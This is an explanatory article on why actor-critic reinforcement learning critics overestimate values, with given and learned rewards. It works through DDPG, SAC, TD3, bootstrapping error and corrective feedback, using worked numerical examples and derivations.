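# Critic overestimation in actor-critic reinforcement learning, with given and with learned rewards

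## Actors, critics and where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In an actor-critic method, the agent has two learned functions, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from them. Training fits the critic to the agent's experience and adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly. Because the critic is never exact, this also pushes the actor towards actions the critic rates too highly. The critic's estimates for the actor's choices are therefore too high on average, which researchers call overestimation. They have mostly studied it in tasks where a fixed program computes the reward, but many systems now get their reward from another learned model, which has errors of its own.

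### States, returns and the action value

At each time step the agent observes a state s (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action a (the torques on those joints) and receives a reward r, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state s′. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, so the actor is the agent's policy. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

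R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an episode gives rewards of 2, 0 and 5, then ends. With γ = 0.9, the return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, it is 6.90. The choice of γ matters more when rewards continue for longer. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

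Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, π(s′))]

In the example, the value at the second step is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value at the first is 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 6.05, the same as before. A program can therefore learn about rewards far in the future from single steps.

A critic is a neural network that approximates Q, though some algorithms use one that estimates only the value of the state. A table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, under state-value critics, and DDPG, TD3 and SAC under action-value critics. The distinction matters for overestimation because only an action-value critic gives the actor a gradient over actions to follow.

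### One training step

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is a simple actor-critic method. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues built it from Q-learning in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Q-learning is an older method that picks the action with the highest Q in every state. Finding that action is easy when there are only a few to compare, but an arm with seven joints and just three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and real torques vary continuously. DDPG avoids the search by training the actor to directly output an action with a high Q.

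1. **Act and store.** The actor outputs an action, the program adds random noise so that the agent tries something new, and the environment returns r and s′. The record (s, a, r, s′), called a transition, goes into a replay buffer, which in the original experiments held the latest million.
2. **Form the target.** The program draws a random batch of stored transitions (64 in most of the original experiments) and computes for each one the number that the critic should have output: y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)).
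3. **Fit the critic.** It adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the average of (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. **Move the actor.** It computes how Q would change if the action π(s) changed slightly, and how the action would change if the actor's weights did. Multiplying the two gives the direction in weight space that raises Q, and the actor's weights take a small step that way.

Q′ and π′ are target networks, which are copies of the critic and the actor. At every step, their weights move a small fraction of the way (0.1 per cent in the original) towards the current ones. This keeps the target from jumping with each update to the critic. Without target networks, Lillicrap and colleagues got very poor learning in many environments.

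For example, if step 2 has r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the critic's copy outputs 50 for the next state, the target is 1 + 49.5 = 50.5, and a current estimate of 48 moves up towards it. Only 1 of those 50.5 points came from the environment. Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

DDPG is also off-policy, meaning it learns about the current policy from transitions that older versions of the policy collected. This greatly reduces the data it needs, but it also means that the target uses the critic's estimate for π′(s′), an action the agent may never have tried in that state. The reward doesn't appear in step 4, so the actor learns about reward only through the critic.

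The method remains in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies the same equations to an underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines in simulation. It uses a single critic, and its target networks move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the trained networks at each step.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the best-known alternative, SAC. It keeps the buffer, the bootstrapped target and the gradient through the critic, but its actor outputs a probability distribution and samples an action from it. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness (entropy), weighted by a temperature α, so the target becomes

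y = r + γ[Q′(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

with a′ sampled from the current actor, since SAC keeps no target copy of it. The actor's own objective contains the same bonus. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, a device it takes from TD3, a successor to DDPG. In the tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, DDPG made no progress on the simulated four-legged Ant or on the Humanoid, and SAC learned both.

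### Where the reward comes from

In benchmark tasks the reward is given, meaning that a fixed program computes it and researchers treat the result as the true objective. For the driving game Torcs, Lillicrap and colleagues rewarded the agent for its speed along the track and gave it a penalty of 1 for a collision. On physical robots, a given reward can need extra hardware. When Haarnoja and colleagues taught a three-fingered hand to turn a valve from camera images, they attached a motor to the valve to measure its true position, and used that measurement to compute the reward but not as an input to the policy.

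Often nobody can attach such a sensor or write a formula for a clean table. Researchers can instead fit a function to human judgements or examples and use it in place of r. This function is called a learned reward, or reward model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted theirs to comparisons. They showed people pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The reward model r̂ assigns a number to every step of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the sums over two clips A and B into a probability:

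P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r̂ over A) / [exp(Σ r̂ over A) + exp(Σ r̂ over B)]

This equals a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the difference between the two sums. The predicted probability that people choose A is 50 per cent when the difference is 0, 73 per cent when it is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2. In chess, a gap in Elo points translates into a chance of winning in the same way. Fitting r̂ means minimising cross-entropy loss, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

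People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, so nearly every reward the agent trained on was a prediction about behaviour that nobody had judged. Because the formula depends only on differences in reward, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the predicted preferences between clips of equal length unchanged. The labels therefore do not fix a zero point for the reward, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the output to zero mean and constant spread.

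When the reward is learned, the reward model's output r̂ replaces the reward in the critic's target, and the rest of the target stays the same. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a recent preference-based method, uses r̂(s, a) plus the discounted lower estimate of two critics. Because r̂ keeps changing as labels arrive, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient algorithms that learn from fresh experience. In an off-policy method, the buffer fills up with rewards from outdated models, so *PEBBLE* (2021) relabels all past experience whenever the reward model changes.

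A reward can also be learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. The agent's reward rises with D, the probability the discriminator assigns to a pair being the expert's, and is usually −log(1 − D) or log D. The first is always positive and the second always negative, and this difference in sign can by itself determine what the agent learns.

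Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show this with a task of three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to goal through the middle, while a second policy goes from the middle back to the start once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives the first move D = 1/2, the move to the goal D = 2/3 and the backward move D = 0, so the positive form gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so even a critic with no error would assign the detour a higher value. In response, they also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which earlier methods implicitly set to zero. The positive form can still work well. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*,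 got far better results with it than with the sum of the two forms, mostly on simulated robots whose episodes end when they fail.

Both groups recompute the reward with the newest discriminator each time they sample a transition from the buffer. Blondé and colleagues also block the critic's training signal from reaching the discriminator, because the discriminator would otherwise stop learning its own task.

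Robotics researchers often use something simpler, a classifier that takes a camera image and outputs the probability that the task has succeeded. In *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, the reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 for 0.01. *PAKT* (2026), on assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a memory module, instead gives a reward of 1 if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

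A policy can find states that such a classifier wrongly labels as successes. *SERL* adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure, without checking whether it is one, which turns the success classifier into something close to a discriminator. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) has the program select states for a person to label as success or failure. This takes human time, but it adds new information about the true objective.

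| Source of the reward | What people supply | Reward term in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Given reward | A formula or a sensor | r |
| Preference model | Choices between pairs of clips | r̂(s, a) |
| Discriminator | Expert demonstrations | −log(1 − D) or log D |
| Success classifier | Examples of success, sometimes of failure | log p(success), or 1 above a cut-off and 0 below |

### Measuring overestimation

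Critic error is the critic's estimate minus the policy's actual value, and overestimation bias means that this error is positive on average. We can't observe the actual value directly, but we can estimate it in a simulator by running the current policy and adding up the discounted rewards. These runs are called rollouts.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) set the usual method for measuring overestimation in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. Over a million steps of training on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, DDPG's estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both. Lillicrap and colleagues had earlier plotted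 estimates against the returns of test episodes. They found no systematic bias on simple tasks such as balancing a pole and worse estimates on harder ones, but did not pursue the problem because the policies still worked.

For the comparison to be valid, the rollouts have to use the same policy and discount as the critic's estimate. With SAC, the returns should also include the entropy bonus, because SAC's critic includes future bonuses in the value. If the returns include only rewards, even a perfect critic will appear to overestimate or underestimate, since the entropy of a continuous distribution can be positive or negative. With several critics, the measured gap also depends on whether the reported estimate is their average or their minimum.

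*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) is a recent example of these choices. It compares the average critic output, without the pessimistic adjustments used in training, with reward-only returns. It reports how often the estimate exceeds the return and the size of the absolute difference. Neither number measures the bias, because a critic that is slightly too high in every state overestimates 100 per cent of the time, and an absolute difference does not distinguish too high from too low. On the simulated Humanoid, TQC, a relative of SAC, overestimated more often than the paper's own method but earned a higher return. This can happen because the actor follows the slope of the critic, and a critic that is too high by the same amount for every action still ranks the actions correctly.

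With a learned reward, the same rollouts give two returns, one from the learned reward r̂ and one from the true reward. The sum of r̂ gives the policy's value under the reward that the critic trained on, and the gap between the critic's estimate and that sum is critic error. The gap between the estimate and the sum of the true reward also includes reward error, which is the learned reward minus the true one at each state and action. The true reward is usually unavailable outside experiments. To have both returns, Christiano and colleagues and Bai and colleagues ran tests in which a script with access to the task's hidden reward answered the comparisons in place of a person.

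Even then, subtracting a true return from a critic's estimate under r̂ can give a meaningless number, because preference labels don't determine the zero point of r̂. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every step's reward raises every value by 10 without changing any predicted preference or choice of action.

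## Why improving the policy makes the critic too high

Even if a critic's errors average zero over all the actions in a state, its estimate for the action the agent chooses will be too high on average, because the agent is more likely to choose an action whose value the critic overestimates. The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning with only a few actions.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

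Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The higher estimate is 9 only when both are low, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 11. It averages 10.5, although each estimate on its own averages 10.

In general, if Q̂ is a noisy estimate of the action value,

E[max Q̂(s, a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(s, a)]

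where both maxima run over actions. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, including the truly best one, so its average is at least as high as that action's average. The two sides are equal only if that action comes out on top every time, at least in a tie. When the errors have mean zero, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action, and the left-hand side overestimates it.

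Q-learning puts the highest estimate for the next state into its target. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a main reason why Q-learning with neural networks often failed. They calculated the resulting bias for m equally good actions whose value estimates have independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε.

To derive it, write each error as 2εu − ε, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of the m values of u is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xᵐ. A variable with that distribution has mean m/(m + 1), so

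E[largest error] = 2ε × m/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The average overestimate is ε/3 for two actions, 9ε/11 (about 0.82ε) for ten, and 0.98ε for a hundred. The discount factor shrinks it slightly, so with γ = 0.99 and ten actions the target is too high by 0.81ε on average.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal values. If the best action's value exceeds the second best's by more than 2ε, their error ranges don't overlap, so the best action always has the highest estimate and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places, and a bias near zero in games, where few moves are good. Continuous control is closer to navigation, since neighbouring torques usually have similar values.

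Thrun and Schwartz also calculated how small ε has to be for the agent to learn the best path to a goal. Suppose there are five actions in each state, the goal gives a reward of 1 and the path is 60 actions long. Discounting should give each state on the path a slightly lower value than the next. If overestimation raises a state's value by more than this difference, the agent will rate that state above the next one, which is closer to the goal. Even if all the other values are correct and the discount factor is the best possible, ε has to stay below about 0.0094.

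They tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best function approximator, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest discount factor they tried. With a less successful approximator, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, though no return could exceed 1. An excess that large builds up over many updates.

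### A lower bound for errors of any kind

Real approximation errors are rarely independent, as Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, dropped that assumption. They consider m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C, which is above zero. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least

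√(C/(m − 1))

The original proof is by contradiction, but there is also a short direct one. Let M be the largest error and subtract each error from M. The m differences are nonnegative, and they add up to mM because the errors sum to zero. Their squares add up to mM² + mC. For nonnegative numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so mM² + mC ≤ m²M². Rearranging gives M² ≥ C/(m − 1).

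With ten actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 too high. It is exactly 1/3 too high when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3. The bound falls as the number of actions m grows, because the nine equal overestimates become m − 1 smaller ones. With more typical errors, such as independent standard normal ones, the average largest error instead rises with m. For ten actions it is about 1.54, where each error again has an expected square of 1.

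The bound also holds when nothing is random. In one example, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true value in every state and fitted one polynomial per action to exact true values at selected states, leaving out a different pair of states for each action. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. Polynomials of degree nine were flexible enough to fit every sample, but they had larger errors between samples than polynomials of degree six and produced more overestimation. A larger critic network can therefore overestimate even if it fits its training data perfectly.

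### Bias without a maximum

DDPG's target uses the critic's estimate for the one action that the actor outputs, rather than a maximum over actions. If that action were independent of the critic's errors, zero-mean errors would average out. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*. They trained a tabular actor-critic on a task with a few states and added zero-mean random noise to the values whenever they computed a target. The estimates settled above the optimal values when the target used the maximum over actions, but the noise had little effect when the target used the average over the policy's actions.

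The noise in that test was new each time, so the policy could not adapt to it. But a neural critic's errors persist from one update to the next, and the actor trains on them. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) attributes the bias to actors that overexploit regions where the critic's estimates are too high. Özalp's *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that policy updates selectively exploit even small critic errors.

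Fujimoto and colleagues proved that gradient steps are enough to cause the bias under certain conditions. Let Q be the critic and T the true action value of the current policy. The proof compares two updates that start from the same actor. A step along the critic's gradient gives the policy π₁. A step of the same length along the gradient of T gives π₂, which is hypothetical because nobody knows T during training. Writing Q(π₁) for the critic's average estimate over states when π₁ chooses the action, and likewise for the others, the argument is

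Q(π₁) ≥ Q(π₂) ≥ T(π₂) ≥ T(π₁)

1. **Q(π₁) ≥ Q(π₂).** A function rises fastest along its own gradient. Of two short steps of equal length, the one along the critic's gradient therefore raises the critic's estimate more.
2. **Q(π₂) ≥ T(π₂).** This is an assumption. The critic must not already be too low, on average, for the actions of π₂.
3. **T(π₂) ≥ T(π₁).** The reasoning of the first inequality applies to the true value, which rises most along its own gradient.

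Together they give Q(π₁) ≥ T(π₁), so the critic's average estimate for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value. The proof needs three conditions.

The gradients are normalised so that both steps have the same length. Otherwise, the first inequality can fail. Suppose that raising the action by one unit raises the true value by 2 but the critic's estimate by only 1. If each step is 0.1 times the slope, π₁ moves by 0.1 and π₂ by 0.2, so the critic's estimate is higher for π₂ than for π₁. Fujimoto and colleagues recover the result for ordinary gradients under the stricter condition that the critic matches the true value on average for every policy on the first part of the path from the current policy to π₂.

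**The step must be small.** The gradient gives the best direction only near the current policy. A long step can carry π₁ past a narrow peak in the critic to an action with a lower critic value than π₂'s action. A long step along the true gradient can also overshoot and make the third inequality false.

Improving the policy can raise the critic's error without making its estimates too high, if they started out too low. For example, if the critic is 3 too low for every action and an update raises its error by 0.5, its estimates are still 2.5 too low.

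The proof gives no minimum size for the bias, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that a single update may add very little. Because every term is an average, the critic may still underestimate in individual states. T is the value of taking the new action once and then following the old policy, which differs slightly from the updated policy's own value. Their rollouts on Hopper and Walker2d measured the updated policy's own value, so they are separate evidence that DDPG overestimates.

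Ordinary gradient steps move the actor to actions for which the critic is too high, even when the critic's slope is right on average. Suppose the action is a single number and the critic's slope is the true slope plus an error with mean zero. A small step of size η along the critic's slope changes the critic's estimate by η × (critic's slope)² and the true value by η × (critic's slope) × (true slope). On average, the estimate rises more than the true value does, and the difference is η times the variance of the slope error.

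### A continuous example

Consider one state in which the action a is a single number and its true value is −½ka². The best action is a = 0, with a value of 0, and k measures how sharply the value falls on either side. The reward is given, so any error is the critic's. Let this error be ga, where g is a random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The critic's estimate is then

Q(a) = −½ka² + ga

For any fixed action, the error averages zero over the possible values of g. But the actor responds to g. The critic's slope is g − ka, so the actor climbs until it reaches a = g/k. There the critic's estimate is −g²/2k + g²/k = +g²/2k, and the true value is −g²/2k. The gap between them is g²/k, which averages

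σ²/k

With k = 2 and σ = 1, the expected gap is 0.5. Half of it arises because the critic rates the chosen action 0.25 above the best value any action can achieve. The other half is a real loss, because the chosen action is worth 0.25 less than the best one. The sign of g doesn't affect the gap, because the actor moves in whichever direction the critic wrongly favors.

The following table traces the actor's climb for g = 1 and k = 2.

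| Action | Critic's estimate | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

When the actor is halfway through its move to the critic's maximum, the critic's estimate has risen by three quarters of its total gain, but the true return has fallen by only a quarter of its total loss. The actor can therefore make the critic noticeably too high before its own performance suffers much.

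SAC's actor samples its actions, but in this example sampling doesn't reduce the bias. With temperature α, the policy that maximises SAC's objective is a normal distribution with mean g/k and variance α/k. Because the error is proportional to the action, its average over the samples is again g²/k. Sampling reduces the bias when the critic's errors are bumps narrower than the spread of the actions, because the highs and lows then partly cancel.

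Özalp derives an upper limit on the overestimation from a single soft update. The limit is γ/(2α̃) times the average, over next states, of the largest variance that the critic's estimate has for any action. The parameter α̃ is larger when the actor exploits the critic less completely. The limit assumes that the critic's distribution is bounded, but Özalp's algorithm models it as a normal distribution, which is unbounded.

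The formula σ²/k is a special case of a result from operations research. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study decisions that minimise the average cost over n data points. The cost of the chosen decision on those data is typically lower than its true expected cost, which is known as the optimizer's curse. For an unconstrained decision and a smooth cost, the difference is approximately

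Tr[H⁻¹J]/n

where H is the matrix of curvatures of the expected cost, J describes how much the cost's gradient varies between data points, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. With a single number to choose, H is k, J/n is the variance σ² of the averaged gradient, and the formula gives σ²/k. Their proof also splits the gap in two, comparing the chosen decision with the ideal one first on the data and then in truth.

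For several independent action dimensions, the gaps add up. An arm with seven joints, each with k = 2 and σ = 1, has an expected gap of 3.5. Iyengar and colleagues also find that constraints lower the bias and that it tends to be larger for complex decision rules. In the example, a torque limit that stops the actor before it reaches g/k likewise lowers the gap. The actor's flexibility matters because g varies from state to state. An actor that could output only one action for 100 states with independent errors would respond to the average of the 100 slopes, and its expected gap would be one hundredth as large. A neural network that can adjust its action in each state can exploit far more of the error.

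### Slopes and offsets

Doubling the noise σ in the critic's slope quadruples the gap. A sharper peak in the true value shrinks it. Raising k from 2 to 8 cuts the expected gap from 0.5 to 0.125, because the actor soon reaches actions that are clearly worse, and the critic's estimate starts to fall. At k = 0 every action is equally good and the formula no longer applies, since the actor moves to the edge of its range. If the range is −1 to 1, the critic's estimate there is |g| and the true value is 0. The whole gap is then gain that the critic predicts but the actor doesn't get, as in Thrun and Schwartz's case of equally good actions.

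Narrow bumps in the critic's error make the bias worse. Halving the width of the bumps without changing their height doubles their slopes and makes the gap about four times as large. This holds while the bumps are gentle compared with the curvature of the true value, and the gap can never exceed the height of the bumps. Two critics with the same mean squared error can therefore overestimate by different amounts, so a low training loss does not guarantee a small bias.

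An error that is the same for every action doesn't change the actor's choice, because it has no slope with respect to the action. In the example, adding 5 to the critic everywhere raises the expected gap from 0.5 to 5.5, but the actor still chooses g/k and still loses 0.25 on average. Subtracting 0.5 everywhere brings the expected gap to zero and leaves the action and the loss the same. Critic errors can therefore harm the policy even when the measured bias is zero. If the offset differs between states, however, bootstrapping carries the difference into the values of actions that lead to those states.

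Van Hasselt and colleagues saw both harmless and harmful overestimation in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested, yet it played Pong optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose. That pattern alone doesn't show which caused which, so they also tested a version that changed only the target. In this version, one network chose the next action and another estimated its value, an idea from van Hasselt's earlier *Double Q-learning*. The change reduced both the overestimation and the instability in those two games, which is much stronger evidence that overestimation had hurt performance.

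## How the bias spreads through bootstrapping and when experience corrects it

One actor update may make the critic's value estimates only slightly too high, but bootstrapping passes an error in one state's estimate back to the states before it, and each round of training can add more error.

Let e be the critic's average error on the actions in the replay buffer, and suppose that in every state the actor finds an action whose error is higher by b. The targets are then too high by γ(e + b). Once the critic fits them, its error on the stored actions is also γ(e + b), and the next targets are higher again. Starting from zero, the error becomes γb, then γb + γ²b, and it stops growing when e = γ(e + b), which gives

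e = γb/(1 − γ)

For b = 0.1, this is 9.9 when γ = 0.99 but only 0.9 when γ = 0.9. The error grows gradually, reaching 6.3 after 100 rounds of fitting with γ = 0.99.

A uniform error, such as 9.9 in every state, would not change the actor's choices. But in tasks with episodes that end, the bias grows with distance from the end, because the last transition has no next state and its target is just the reward. For example, the critic correctly assigns a value of 1 to an action that ends the episode immediately with a reward of 1. If another action delays the same reward by ten steps, its true value is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, but ten biased targets add 0.95 to the critic's estimate. The estimate is then 1.85, so the agent chooses the delayed reward.

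Fujimoto and colleagues express the accumulation as an identity. Training never makes the critic match its target exactly, so every state and action keeps a residual error δ, the target minus the estimate:

Q(s, a) = r + γE[Q(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a)

Substituting the same equation for Q(s′, a′), and again for each later step, gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

The critic therefore learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of future residuals. If its estimate is 0.1 above the target at every step, so that δ = −0.1, the estimate ends up 10 too high. This matches the earlier calculation, in which 9.9 came through the target and 0.1 from the actor's choice of the current action.

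Random residuals alone cause less error. If they are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. But an actor that selects for high residuals turns this noise into bias. The sum is also taken over states and actions that the current policy would visit, while training reduces the residuals of stored transitions, one small batch at a time.

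### The loop between critic and actor

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much of this growth depends on the actor. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they tracked the critic's average value for a randomly selected state at three target network speeds. At each update, the target networks moved all the way to the current weights (equivalent to having no target networks), a tenth of the way, or a hundredth of the way.

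With a fixed policy, the critic's values were more volatile without target networks, but they converged similarly at all three target-network update speeds. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast-moving target networks made the values diverge. In this test, bootstrapping from a rapidly changing critic therefore caused divergence only when the actor also responded to the critic's errors. The published comparison covers a single robot.

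The formula for e suggests why. It assumes that b is constant, but a network with larger outputs usually makes larger errors too, which gives the actor more to exploit. If b increases by c times e, then e has a finite limit only if γ(1 + c) is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the critic diverges once c exceeds about 0.0101, which is roughly one extra point of error gained by the actor for every hundred points of existing error.

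Fujimoto and colleagues describe a loop in which a poor policy makes the values diverge through overestimation, and inaccurate values make the policy poor. If the critic overrates an action in some state, the actor adopts it, and the overrated value enters the target of every transition that leads to that state. The critic then raises its estimates for the actions that lead there, and the actor starts to favour those as well. TD3 updates the policy less often than the critic, which is meant to slow this loop.

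Starting from a good policy does not necessarily prevent the problem. Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, analyse training that starts from a previously learned policy, in tasks with finitely many states and actions. They write the value of each new policy as the value an exact update would have reached, plus one error from the critic and one from the actor. If these errors are biased by more than a negligible amount, the gap to the best policy stays above zero however good the starting policy was.

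### How experience corrects an overestimate

Overestimating an action's value also makes the agent more likely to try that action and collect the data that would correct the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. For example, if the critic rates action A at 14 and action B at 12, when their true values are 10 and 12, the agent tends to choose A and collect data that can lower its estimate.

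1. The actor chooses A, because the critic rates it higher.
2. The environment returns the reward that A really earns, and the program stores it in the replay buffer. (A learned reward would supply a prediction here, which may contain the very error that needs correcting.)
3. Training on that transition pulls the estimate for A down.
4. When the estimate falls below 12, the actor switches to B.

This works well in a bandit, where each episode is a single action, because the reward is the whole target. In longer tasks, most of the target is another estimate. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 9 that the critic rates at 13. Ignoring discounting, A is worth 10, but its target is 1 + 13 = 14, which matches the critic's current estimate for A. Trying A again won't lower that estimate until the estimate for the next state falls. The correction has to start at later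 steps, where the actual rewards are lower than the critic estimated, and spread back one target at a time.

Kumar and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a tree of seven states. Every episode starts at the root, follows two branches and ends at one of four leaves, where the agent receives its reward. The agent passes the root in every episode, but it reaches a given leaf only a quarter of the time if it chooses at random, and some leaves far less often once it has a preference. Training therefore concentrates on the root, whose targets depend on the least-trained states. The critic also shares parameters between states, so fitting a wrong target at one state can make a correct value at another state wrong. Training from the leaves upwards avoids most of these errors.

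They also measured the effect in small tasks where they could compute the optimal values. They gave the learner every possible transition, to rule out missing data as the cause, and varied only how much weight each transition received. In the bandit version, error fell where the policy went most often, until learning converged at around iteration 25. With bootstrapped targets, error tended to grow for long periods at the states the policy visited most.

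Their theorem describes a family of tasks with 2ᴴ states in which Q-learning, if it converges at all, needs at least on the order of γ⁻ᴴ updates, even though the critic can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. This bound grows exponentially with H, but for γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ⁻ᴴ is only about 2.7. At common discount factors, the experiments are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem.

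The remedy, DisCor, trains a second network, Δ, to estimate the accumulated error in the critic's value for each state and action. Δ also has a bootstrapped target, |Q(s, a) − y| + γΔ(s′, a′). Each transition is weighted in proportion to exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ), where τ sets how sharply the weight falls as Δ grows, so the critic learns mostly from transitions whose targets are probably accurate. Prioritised replay, a common technique, instead favours transitions with a large gap between estimate and target. It did badly in Kumar and colleagues' robot tests, and they suggest that a large gap may just mean the target is wrong.

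MT10 is a benchmark in which one agent learns ten robot manipulation tasks together. After 500,000 steps, SAC with DisCor had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for ordinary SAC, and its success rate was 50 per cent higher. The benefit was small on the usual simulated walkers, but SAC already did well there and had little room to improve, so those results don't show whether corrective feedback was working.

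### Old data in the buffer

Even when the agent tries the overrated action, the new transition joins a buffer full of old ones. For example, a task might have one state that always leads back to itself and a reward that is always 0, so every action is worth 0. The critic is Q(a) = wa, where the weight w starts slightly above zero. The buffer contains only the action 1, but the actor prefers larger actions and outputs its maximum of 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the stored action is 0.99 × 1.5w = 1.485w. Each time the critic fits its targets, w grows by 48.5 per cent, even though every reward is 0.

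If the buffer contained only the action 1.5, the critic would fit 1.5w to 0.99 times its old value, and w would shrink by 1 per cent a round. With a half-and-half mixture, the least-squares fit still increases w by 14 per cent. The critic can represent the correct answer, w = 0, but w begins to shrink towards it only when the actor's current action makes up about 96 per cent of the data.

A neural network has many more weights and can often fit both actions at once, so the required share should usually be much lower. The example is a simple case of a general result for critics that are linear in fixed features. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) split the matrix that determines stability into two parts. The first would be safe if each old policy were evaluated on its own data. The second depends on the difference between the old policies and the current one, and unless that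 difference is zero, training is not guaranteed to be stable.

### Many updates for each new transition

The balance between old and new data also depends on the update-to-data ratio, the number of gradient steps per environment step. Standard off-policy methods use a ratio of about 1, as *R2R2* (2026) notes, while recent ones use around 20 to learn more from limited experience. At a ratio of 20, errors in the actor and the critic can affect each other over 20 updates before the agent collects a new transition.

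Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, studied an extreme version of this. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, they collected 1,000 random transitions and trained SAC on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, then resumed normal training. The critic's values started at a reasonable level and later diverged, even for the states and actions in the buffer. Agents given more initial updates took longer to start learning afterwards and generally performed worse. Most recovered once new data contradicted the inflated values, but this took many samples.

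Hussing and colleagues suspected that the divergence began with out-of-distribution actions in the targets. Memorisation alone would not explain it, since a critic that had merely memorised its 1,000 transitions should have valued them about correctly. When they added a penalty that kept the actor close to actions in the buffer, the divergence became much smaller but did not disappear. They attribute the rest to the optimiser, Adam, which carries momentum over from earlier gradients and can keep pushing values up, though the evidence for this is more preliminary.

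The critic's values also diverged in ordinary training, when SAC trained a simulated humanoid to run with 32 updates per step. They diverged at unpredictable times, not only near the start. SAC already uses the lower of two critics' estimates, so twin critics alone don't prevent this divergence.

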